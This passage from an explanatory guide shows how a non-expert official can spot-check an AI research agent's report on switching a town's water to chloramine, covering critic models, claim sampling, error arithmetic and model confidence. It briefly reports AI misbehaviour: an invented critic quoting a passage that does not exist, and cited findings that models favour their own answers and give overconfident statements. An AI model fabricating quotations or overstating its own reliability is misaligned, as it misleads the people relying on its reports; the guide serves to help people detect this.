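For the fifth step, both requests should be about the same statement, one that the sources could settle, such as "Switching to chloramine would lower trihalomethanes in this town's groundwater by at least 47%". If one request were about the 60% average and the other about the cost of switching, both cases could be right and the official would have nothing to decide between. The official should also alternate which case they read first from claim to claim, because an argument's position can influence a judge. Carro and colleagues produced every debate in both orders for this reason.

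Suppose the critic returns the four objections in the table, all invented for this example.

| Objection | What the official finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Page 7 gives an average fall of 25%, and 60% only for August" | The passage is on page 7 | Correct the report's sentence |
| "Page 12 says that the sampling was unreliable" | Page 12 contains no such passage | Discard the objection, and check the critic's other quotations with extra care |
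| "The limit of 80 micrograms per litre does not exist" | The regulator's website lists the limit | Keep the limit in the report |
| "The method probably underestimates some by-products" | The critic gives no passage | Add it to the questions for the chemist |

The official should treat the case for the claim the same way. A persuasive defence of the 60% figure is worth nothing if its main quotation comes from the paper's summary of someone else's study. If the two sides accurately quote different passages, the report has probably left out a condition, such as the month or the type of water. The report's sentence then needs that condition, whichever side argued better.

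The official can test the critic as they tested the chemist, by planting errors in some of the sentences it checks. If the critic misses the planted errors, its "none found" on the other sentences is only weak evidence that they are correct. The official can repeat the test with different sentences at little cost.

A critic that passes will still miss many errors. In Song's experiment, neither Claude nor GPT-5.4 found 65 of the 150 planted errors in the best pair of reviews. Missing parts were among the hardest to notice, and GPT-5.4 found only 21% of them in an average review. So even after two models have found nothing wrong, the official should still use an independent review of the field to look for evidence the report omitted.

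## How many claims to check: a worked example

At five minutes each, checking the 200 claims in the official's report would take almost 17 hours, and a single difficult claim can take hours, as Huang and colleagues found. An official with one free afternoon needs a spot-check, which means checking a sample of claims in order to judge the whole report. Suppose the official has already read the report and divides three hours like this:

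| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| List the claims and mark the key ones | 25 minutes |
| Check all ten key claims, at nine minutes each | 90 minutes |
| Check 20 of the other 190 claims, drawn at random, at three minutes each | 60 minutes |
| Complete the record | 5 minutes |

Three minutes is usually enough to open a web page and check one of the report's numbers against it, but not to read a long paper, so the official should expect to leave a few claims unresolved.

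### Why there are two samples

The official checks the key claims to see whether the decision rests on an error, and the random ones to see how common errors are in the rest of the report. Suppose the report's only error is the 60% fall in trihalomethanes. A random sample of 20 claims out of 200 would include that claim only 10% of the time, so the official would probably find nothing wrong and still give the council bad advice. The official can learn little about the other 190 claims from the key ones, because the key ones were picked for their importance.

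Financial auditors make the same distinction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Under its standard *AS 1105*, auditors may test "key items" that are important, suspicious or prone to error, but they can't project the results to the items they did not test. Under *AS 2315*, any items they examine in full are no longer part of the group to be sampled. The official therefore draws the 20 random claims from the 190 that remain.

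*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows how much error rates can differ between random and doubtful claims. An expert reviewed 100 claims about heart treatment that an automatic checker had accepted. Two of the 89 claims drawn at random were wrong (2.2%), compared with three of the 11 that AI judges had disputed (27.3%). The combined error rate was 5%, but disputed claims made up a larger share of the 100 than of the full set, so the weighted estimate for the full set was lower, at 3.2%. The 27.3% is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 claims, but the gap supports checking doubtful claims first and keeping their results separate.

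### Listing the claims

To draw claims at random, the official needs a complete list of them, and people are not good at making one. For *FactReview* (2026), ten master's and PhD students listed the claims in research papers from their own areas. They found 68.3% of the claims in a combined list, while an AI system found 88.1%. The official can ask a model to number every claim in the report. The official should then skim the text for any claims the model missed.

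The official finds the key claims by working backwards from the recommendation. Switching to chloramine makes sense only if the town's water is over the limit, the switch would bring it under, the town can afford the equipment, and so on. The official adds to the key list any claim in the report that would undermine the case for switching if it were false.

Before starting, the official also has to decide what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by three AI products. The share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. In this example, a claim fails if its cited source does not support it as written. A failure is minor if another source in the report supports the claim, moderate if the cited source supports a weaker version, and serious if the cited source contradicts the claim or the official can find no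 support for it.

### The chance of finding an error

Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong. A claim drawn at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such claims are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that *n* checks find at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of the claims are wrong and the official checks 20, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This formula allows the same claim to be drawn twice. If the official draws 20 different claims from a list of 200, the chance that all are right is 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181, or about 11%, so the chance of finding an error rises to 89%.

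These figures assume that the official recognises every error. If the official catches only a share *s* of them, *sp* replaces *p* in the formula. If *s* is 60%, the chance that 20 checks expose an error falls to 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%. A 60% catch rate is realistic, since even the specialists in the DeepFact study did about that well when they worked alone.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same formula to plan audits of whether AI developers understand their own research. The table gives the paper's numbers for a perfect checker at error rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The bottom row and the last column are calculated with the same formula.

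| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks for a 90% chance of finding an error | Checks for a 99% chance | Checks for a 90% chance if the checker catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 76 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 38 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 15 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 7 |

### What a clean sample allows

Suppose the official checks 30 random claims and finds no errors. To see how high the true error rate could still be, find the *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

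(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

A quicker version, known as the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 checks. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they haven't seen it yet. They advise using it only for samples larger than 30. For the official's 20 claims, the rule gives 15%, while the exact limit is 14%.

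A medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Likewise, if the official catches only 60% of errors, the true error rate could still be about 16% even when 30 checks find no errors.

Showing that errors are rare enough to ignore takes many more checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, considers drafts in which any error takes five minutes to find on average. An error takes ten minutes to fix if someone finds it and wastes ten hours if nobody does. Under his model, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this threshold would take 352 drafts in a row without an error.

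### When errors are common

Finding one unsupported citation in a research agent's report is often no surprise. If half the citations are unsupported, someone who checks five will find at least one unsupported citation 97% of the time. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, between 23% and 61% of the commercial models' citations lacked support, so a single failure in 20 checks would be better than expected. The useful questions are therefore how many claims fail and how badly.

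Checking 20 claims gives only a rough estimate of how many of the report's claims would fail. If six of the 20 fail, the best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%. If 24 of 80 failed, the estimate would still be 30% and the interval would narrow to roughly 20% to 40%, but the extra 60 checks would take another three hours. For most decisions, that time is better spent on the key claims.

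### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula works even when errors are bunched together, provided the official draws single claims at random from the whole report rather than checking one section from start to finish. Suppose the report has ten sections of 20 claims, and all 20 errors are in the section on costs. An official who checks one section chosen at random has a 10% chance of finding any errors, compared with 89% for one who draws 20 claims from the whole report. An official who draws two claims at random from each section is certain to find at least one error, and would still have an 89% chance if the errors were spread evenly across the sections.

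Errors can also cluster around a source. Reports from Asta, a research assistant made by the institute Ai2, typically contain 74 to 78 in-text citations and cite the same works repeatedly, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). An agent that misreads one of those works could get several claims wrong. In the cardiology review, two of the five errors were the same incorrect heart-rate threshold, which appeared in two answers.

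If the official checks several claims from one source because they are close together, those checks provide less information than checks of the same number of claims drawn separately. Ignoring this can make a result look more certain than it is. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports a result on planted defects that did not hold after a correction for clustering.

Choosing claims that are easy to check causes a different problem. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a human audit of papers written by AI systems. In four of the papers, the auditors found one error in 559 numerical entries (0.2%) but five in 150 sentences that made a claim (3.3%). The errors that survived were mostly claims broader than the study justified. A reader who checked only the numbers, which are easy to look up, would have found almost no errors.

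Claims without citations are also easy to leave out. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that automatic citation checkers usually skip them, even though an earlier citation may cover them. In its example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of a new kind of solar cell, and the next sentence relies on the same source to explain the improvement. A later sentence says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, but this claim has no source anywhere. If 60 of the official's 200 claims have no citation, a sample of the other 140 gives no information about those 60. The official should include them in the sample, look for a citation earlier in the section that covers them, and search for a source if there is none.

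A checker who can't recognise a certain kind of error won't find it by checking more claims. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every document and still miss the misstatements in them. The official might accept every sentence that confuses "trihalomethane formation potential" with the amount in tap water, whether they check 20 claims or 200. AI checkers can also miss most errors. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), a person found 13 errors in a set of numbers from AI-written drafts. A program that recalculated the numbers caught 11 of them, and an AI auditor caught two.

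Sampling the report's claims can't reveal what it omits either, so the official also needs an independent review of the field. PCAOB's equivalent of an omission is an unrecorded purchase, which an auditor can find only by starting from another list, such as later payments.

### How repeated checks combine

Several imperfect checks may be enough when one isn't. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this is true. An interactive proof is a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. In the paper's version, an AI model defends a claim and a person with limited time checks details of it.

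In the main example, a conference organiser checks a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks whether the schedule meets it, using the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each round has at least a 1% chance of picking a failed requirement.

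Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, which is 99% here. Let *c* be the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes a real check is then at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by this number after every pass. If they tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, they accept the claim once the value reaches 1/0.05, or 20. They reject it as soon as a check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule keeps that risk at or below 5%, whatever defence the model generates.

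The rule can require many checks. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, a false claim passes each check with a probability of up to 0.991, and the value reaches 20 only after 332 passes in a row. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less than a third of the work and would settle the question if the organiser made no mistakes. Random checks are therefore a poor way to show that a list contains no errors, which is another reason to check every key claim.

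Random checks work better for a weaker statement, such as "no more than 10% of the other claims fail". A checker who catches every failure needs 29 passes in a row to support it, close to the 30 from the rule of three. A checker who catches 60% of failures needs 49.

A strict rule also rejects many true statements. If only 5% of the claims fail, the statement "no more than 10% fail" is true, but 29 random checks would all pass only 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a general version of this trade-off, in which each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but also gives a true one another chance to fail because the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake.

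A few checks are enough when each one is likely to catch an error. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that has multiplied two large grids of numbers. A known test using random zeros and ones catches a wrong product at least half the time. They calculate, from assumed rates of human and model error, that five of these tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication would be an exact check in principle, but they assume that a person might get it wrong 6.2% of the time. The comparison depends on that assumption, and redoing the multiplication would be the better check if people found it easier.

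For the official, the multiplication is valid only under these conditions:

- The official fixes the list of claims before questioning the model, and draws from it at random.
- The claim stays the same throughout. If the model revises it, the count starts again.
- The official compares the claim with the source itself, because a persuasive explanation is not a passed check.
- The official's catch rate never falls below the assumed minimum, whatever happened in earlier checks.

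The condition on the catch rate is the hardest to meet. If an official checked a claim three times, and each check had an independent 60% chance of catching an error, the official would catch it 94% of the time. But an official who misunderstands a technical term will probably misunderstand it every time, so the chance stays near 60%. Looking up the term or asking a chemist raises the chance more than rereading the passage.

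Nobody has tested the procedure with people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but the simulations didn't use the fixed checks and threshold that the proof requires. On one set of science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of another model's false answers and 67% of its true ones without any change. On a harder set, it accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones. When a subject is too hard for the questioner, an answer it accepts may be no more likely to be true than one that was never questioned.

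### Stopping rules

The official should write down when to stop before opening any source, because early results can affect how carefully people check. Lijo tested a related effect on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures each from company filings. When the reviewer was told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. A person might also check less carefully after ten claims in a row have passed, though the experiment did not include people.

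The official adopts these rules:

1. Draw the 20 random claims before checking anything, two from each of the report's ten sections, and never replace a hard claim with an easier one.
2. Check all ten key claims and all 20 random ones, however the first few turn out.
3. Stop after nine minutes on a key claim or three on a random one, and mark the claim "unresolved" if there is still no answer.
4. After a serious error, check the other claims that cite the same source, but leave them out of the random results.
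5. Make no recommendation while any key claim is contradicted or unresolved.
6. If three or more random claims have serious errors, stop sampling and treat every unchecked claim in the report as unverified.

The threshold of three in the last rule is a compromise. If 5% of the claims have serious errors, the official will find three or more in 20 checks only 8% of the time, and so will seldom give up on a fairly sound report. If 30% have serious errors, an official who recognises them will find three or more 96% of the time.

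When an auditor can't examine some items, for instance because a document is missing, the PCAOB lets the auditor leave them unexamined if counting them all as errors would not change the conclusion. *PaperAnchor* similarly gives a range for the error rate in its random sample of 300 numbers. Two AI auditors agreed that 13 were wrong and disagreed about nine, so the error rate was about 4%, or about 7% if all nine were wrong.

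### The completed record

In this version of the example, Halvorsen's paper reports an average fall of 25%, and every plant in the study treated river water. All the findings below are invented.

| Claims | What the official found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Key: chloramine lowers trihalomethanes by 60% | The average fall was 25%, and 60% occurred only in August | Failed, serious |
| Key: the result applies to the town's water | The plants treated river water, and the town pumps groundwater | Unresolved, ask a chemist |
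| Key: the new equipment costs $400,000 | The supplier's price leaves out installation | Failed, moderate |
| Key: the limit is 80 micrograms per litre | The regulator's website gives the same limit | Supported |
| Key: the town's water contains 150 | The town's test records agree | Supported |
| Key: five other claims | The sources agree with the report | Supported |
| Random: 13 claims | The sources agree with the report | Supported |
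| Random: three claims | The cited page lacks the claim, but another source in the report has it | Failed, minor |
| Random: two claims | The report dropped a qualifier, such as "in summer" | Failed, moderate |
| Random: one claim | The report says that 14 nearby towns have switched, and the source says four | Failed, serious |
| Random: one claim | The source is behind a paywall | Unresolved |

Checking the key claims is enough to answer the immediate question. A 25% fall would leave the water well over the limit, so the report's case for switching does not hold. The official would have reached the same conclusion even if all 20 random claims had passed.

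Six of the 20 random claims failed, or seven if the one behind the paywall counts as a failure. That is 30% to 35%, or about 57 to 67 of the 190 claims outside the key list. Following PCAOB's method, the official adds the failures among the key claims, which gives about 59 to 70 of the 200. This range reflects only the uncertainty about unresolved claims. Allowing for sampling chance as well, anywhere from about 20 to 110 of the 190 could fail.

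The true share of unsupported claims may also be higher because the official missed some. If the official recognises 60% of them and never rejects a supported claim, finding six in 20 would suggest a true share of about 50%. Planting known errors among the random claims, and leaving them out of the count, would give a rough estimate of the share the official catches.

Serious errors appear to be much less common than failures in general. The sample contained one, which suggests a rate of 5%, or about ten of the 190 claims, though with so few checks the rate could be as high as 25%. Under the fourth rule, the official also checked three other claims that cited the same page about nearby towns and found another wrong number. The official corrected it but did not add it to the random sample's results, because the official had picked those three claims on suspicion.

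## How far to rely on a report you cannot judge

According to the official's record, the report's case for switching does not hold, but about 170 of its claims remain unchecked. Suppose the official asks a chemist about groundwater, and the chemist says chloramine would not bring the town within the limit. The official passes this on to the research agent, which replies with a fluent page on why the chemist is wrong. The official doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which of them is right.

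### Two experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether novices can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other without becoming experts themselves. He was responding to another philosopher, John Hardwig, who held that laypeople's trust in experts is blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. The experts' arguments. A novice can seldom judge the technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none.
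2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals of the experts by people who know the field, including degrees and professional licences.
4. The experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding.
5. The experts' track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Newcomers can check some of an expert's past answers because some statements that only experts can judge today will be obvious to everyone later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A person who keeps getting such predictions right is probably an expert.

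Agreement counts only if it is at least partly independent. Suppose a novice already knows that expert X accepts a claim, and then learns that expert Y accepts it too. By Bayes' rule, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is false).

If Y always copies X, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The odds also don't change if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases. Y's agreement adds evidence for X only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

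In the earlier example with two AI checkers, 150 claims are true and 50 are false, so the odds that a claim is true start at 3 to 1. One checker's approval raises the odds to 12 to 1. Approval from both raises them to 48 to 1 if the checkers' errors are independent, but only to 18 to 1 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. But he agrees that just counting experts is often a bad idea, so the official still has reason to find out how each expert reached their opinion.

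Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects more broadly that using Goldman's criteria to settle a real dispute takes the expertise that novices lack. A well-prepared speaker can out-argue a genuine expert. Scientists constantly rely on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Even track records can be hard to judge. For example, a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

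### The same evidence for an AI report

Goldman considered quick, smooth replies a weak sign of expertise, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing more. They are an even weaker sign in a language model, which can answer any objection fluently within seconds. The agent's page about the chemist is useful only for the sources it cites, which the official can open.

Agreement from other AI models is limited evidence that a report is correct, because models share many errors. An AI model has no degree to check, and the nearest equivalent is a benchmark score, but a newcomer would have to know which benchmark to trust. Scores can also depend on which model does the judging. The best system in *DRACO* scored 20 points lower when a different model judged the same reports.

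The agent's maker has an interest in selling it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) mentions a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. Models also tend to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, this difference in presentation raised confidence from nearly 0% to as much as 60%. An agent is therefore a poor judge of whether to rely on its own report or on a chemist.

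An agent that answers easy questions well may do worse on hard ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six agents a folder of invented financial documents and asked each agent 41 questions three times. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the agents correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions that took two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of questions that took five. Only seven questions took five look-ups, and Sánchez warns that some of his conclusions depend on how the software graded the answers. Still, someone who had tested an agent only on the easy questions would probably have trusted it too much on the hard ones.

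Even if the agent has reliably found bus timetables and meeting minutes for a year, the official knows little about how well it combines a chemistry paper with a town's water readings. A better test is to look at results anyone can read. The page about nearby towns names four that have switched to chloramine. The official can ask each where its water comes from and what its trihalomethane readings were before and after the switch. If readings fell by 20% to 30% in the towns with wells, that supports the chemist, though the official should also ask whether those towns changed anything else at the same time.

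### Stated confidence and hedging

The official could also ask the agent how sure it is, or look for hedges such as "might" in the report. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether five openly available models hedge without being asked to. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name.

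When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time and answered the rest of the time. Across both versions, 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a hedge is a reason to check, but unhedged answers need checking too. These were short quiz and exam questions, so the rates may differ for research reports. The official can prevent some guesses by including details such as "the town pumps groundwater" in the question.

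The confidence percentages that models state are useful for some models and tasks but not for others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and the models gave the probability that each answer was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105), but five models did worse than the random guesser.

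Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested six models on judging a writer's age. It was more confident when it was wrong, as were Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Models that report the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%.

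Confidence was even less reliable on harder tasks. In *VIALS* (2026), which tested models on life-science images, high-confidence answers were right at most 30% of the time. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that web-browsing agents averaged 65% confidence at the end of their tasks but succeeded at only 31% of them.

Confidence scores for individual claims might help the official decide what to check first. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), average confidence was 92% for supported claims in biographies and 83% for contradicted ones. The difference was useful for ranking claims, but a reader would probably have accepted one marked 83%. The sample had only five contradicted claims, and the test on writers' ages shows that the ranking can be backwards.

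*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a research agent that attaches confidence scores to its claims. Yuan and colleagues point out that such scores are hard to calibrate for open-ended reports, which have no answer key. On a set of research-style questions, their system's normalised calibration error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect. That is only slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36, though they call it notably low.

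Hedging phrases don't have a fixed meaning either. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured how consistent 13 models' answers were when the models used a given phrase. For GPT-5, estimates of the confidence behind each phrase, based on one set of questions, were off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on other sets. Even if the official learned what "likely" means in the agent's reports on roads, it could mean something else in a report on water.

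Hedges in the wrong places may also do harm. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI's errors when there were no hedges and 34% when the researchers placed a hedge on every error. When hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the errors that were left unhedged, compared with 56% without hedges. That rise may be due to chance, but readers could easily take the lack of a hedge as a sign that a sentence is reliable.

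### Citation counts and warnings

A long list of citations is no better a sign of accuracy. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, the models that gave the most citations tended to have the least support for them. But citations can still influence readers. In *Search Arena* (2025), which analysed people's preferences between AI answers, irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones did. In an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), one citation raised trust about as much as five.

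Readers in other studies paid more attention to the quality of citations. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, favoured citations that supported the answer and cared little about how many there were. People in the *Citations and Trust* experiment also trusted answers less when the citations were random. The studies differ in their users and questions, so they don't establish how often a newcomer would notice a bad citation.

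General warnings that AI can make mistakes help little. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong answers from AI advisers. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism, so it is often unclear why an intervention worked or failed.

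Kıyak and colleagues found that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took its advice on diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI without reducing the influence of specific false statements. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. All three reduced over-reliance in some cases but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

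More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues found that people caught more errors when they had descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. The official's note to the council should therefore say that the 60% figure failed its check and that the effect on groundwater is unknown, because a general warning that the report was written with AI and may contain errors would give the council nothing to act on.

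### When another check is worth its cost

Calibrated reliance means trusting a report according to how often it is right and what an error would cost. The official should keep checking as long as the expected loss that the next check would prevent is greater than the cost of the check. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *s* the chance that the check catches the error in time, *L* the loss from acting on the error and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

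*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

The official rarely knows *p*, but can calculate the minimum at which the check is worth its cost, *c*/(*sL*). The table gives this minimum for two uses of the report, before the official has checked anything. All the figures are invented, including the $30 an hour for the official's time.

| | Reading list | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the claim is wrong | $5, for ten minutes spent on a useless paper | $400,000, for equipment that does not solve the problem |
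| Cost of a check | $1.50, for three minutes | $4.50, for nine minutes |
| Chance that the check catches an error | 60% | 60% |
| The check pays if the chance of error is above | 50% | about 1 in 53,000 |

The official should start on the reading list without checking it first, unless more than half the entries are likely to be useless. Before making the purchase, the official should check every key claim, however reliable the report seems.

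The rule also shows when to stop checking. Suppose the key claim about chloramine has a 5% chance of being wrong, and each check catches 60% of errors and never rejects a true claim. Each time the claim passes, another check is less useful, as the next table shows.

| The claim has passed checks by | Chance that it is still wrong | Expected loss that the next check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | $12,000 |
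| The official | 2.1% | about $4,900 |
| The official and one chemist | 0.8% | about $2,000 |
| The official and two chemists | 0.3% | about $810 |
| The official and three chemists | 0.1% | about $320 |

If three hours of a chemist's time cost $450, the official should consult up to three chemists but not a fourth. This assumes that each chemist has a 60% chance of catching an error the others missed, but chemists with similar training may overlook the same things. A second chemist is worth the fee only if they would catch at least about 13% of the errors that the official and the first chemist missed. Below that, the official might do better to pay a laboratory to treat samples of the town's water with chloramine and measure the result.

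Reducing the possible loss can be cheaper than checking more. Suppose the supplier will rent the town the equipment for a $20,000 trial. After the official's own check, hiring a chemist would reduce the expected loss by only about $250, less than the chemist's fee. But this calculation includes only money, so if the change could release lead from old pipes, the official should still ask a chemist before the trial starts.

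The formula also leaves out the harm of wrongly rejecting a good plan. If a mistaken objection could keep the town from meeting the limit, the official should count that harm as a drawback of the check, or get a second opinion before acting on the objection.

### Four levels of reliance

The official doesn't have to accept or reject the report as a whole. The table lists four ways to use it, from least to most demanding.

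| Use | Example | What the official needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Learn what trihalomethanes are and what to ask a chemist | Nothing, provided that no decision depends on what the report says |
| Sources | Use the bibliography as a reading list | The works themselves, since the official will read them instead of the report |
| Checked claims | Tell the council that the limit is 80 micrograms per litre | A passed check for every claim the decision depends on |
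| The whole report | Adopt its recommendation and repeat its figures | Passed checks for all key claims, few serious errors in a random sample, an independent review that agrees and an expert who finds nothing important missing |

Even using the report only for orientation has a risk, because the official may never ask about a topic that it leaves out, such as lead. Reading an independent overview as well reduces this risk.

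The official's report is good enough for the first three uses. The limit and the town's current readings passed their checks, so they can go into the advice to the council. The recommendation can't, because it depends on a claim that failed its check.

Few newcomers will have enough evidence to act on a whole report when much is at stake. They need far less evidence when the loss from a mistake would be small and easy to reverse. For example, someone choosing a museum to visit on Saturday doesn't need to check a random sample of 20 claims.

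### When to start afresh

The official should stop using the report's text, rather than try to repair it, if several key claims fail, a random sample contains three or more serious errors, or the report answers the wrong question. The sources may still be useful, so the official can keep the bibliography after removing any works that don't exist.

Checking the remaining 170 or so claims at three minutes each would take the official more than eight hours and cost about $250. That is less than a chemist would charge, but the official would miss some errors and learn little about what the report omits. Even with every sentence corrected, the report would still be about chloramine and would not compare all the ways to treat the water.

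Hiring an expert to start from scratch makes sense when the decision is expensive and depends on questions that no source clearly answers. The official is now in this position. The case for chloramine has failed, but the town still has to act because its water is over the limit.

The expert should start with the town's problem, "How can we get below 80 micrograms per litre?", before reading the report. They might recommend removing organic matter before disinfection, which the official would not have considered while checking sentences about chloramine. The official can then show the expert the report and ask whether any of its sources change the answer.

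### Whether a newcomer's trust can be justified

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that citizens don't need to assess the science themselves if they can reliably judge which experts are trustworthy and whether those experts agree. She develops criteria for both judgments, applies them to climate change, and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can use them easily.

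AI reports have an advantage here because much of the checking involves comparing texts. The official didn't need to know chemistry or trust the agent to find that Halvorsen's average was 25%, or that the supplier's price left out installation.

Levy gives the pessimistic view. He accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's, but says they use them to extend trust they already have. The official accepts the limit of 80 because the regulator's website confirms it. Someone who distrusts the regulator could follow the same steps with other websites and reach a different answer. More careful checking wouldn't help that person, because the sources they start from are bad.

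Levy's argument is strongest for long-running public disputes in which one side imitates expertise. He acknowledges that disputes tend not to last when the relevant record is easy to understand, and the record behind many claims in a research report is easy to understand. The official can have good reason to trust such a claim once it has passed its checks, provided that the regulator, journals and other sources deserve trust. But a claim that has passed gives little reason to trust another that nobody has checked.

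Levy's argument is harder to answer when the question is whether results from river water apply to the town's wells. The official can choose a chemist who has published on groundwater, read the chemist's reasons and ask other towns for their results. But if two such chemists disagreed about the chemistry and no other town had tried the change, the official would have no reliable way to tell which was right.
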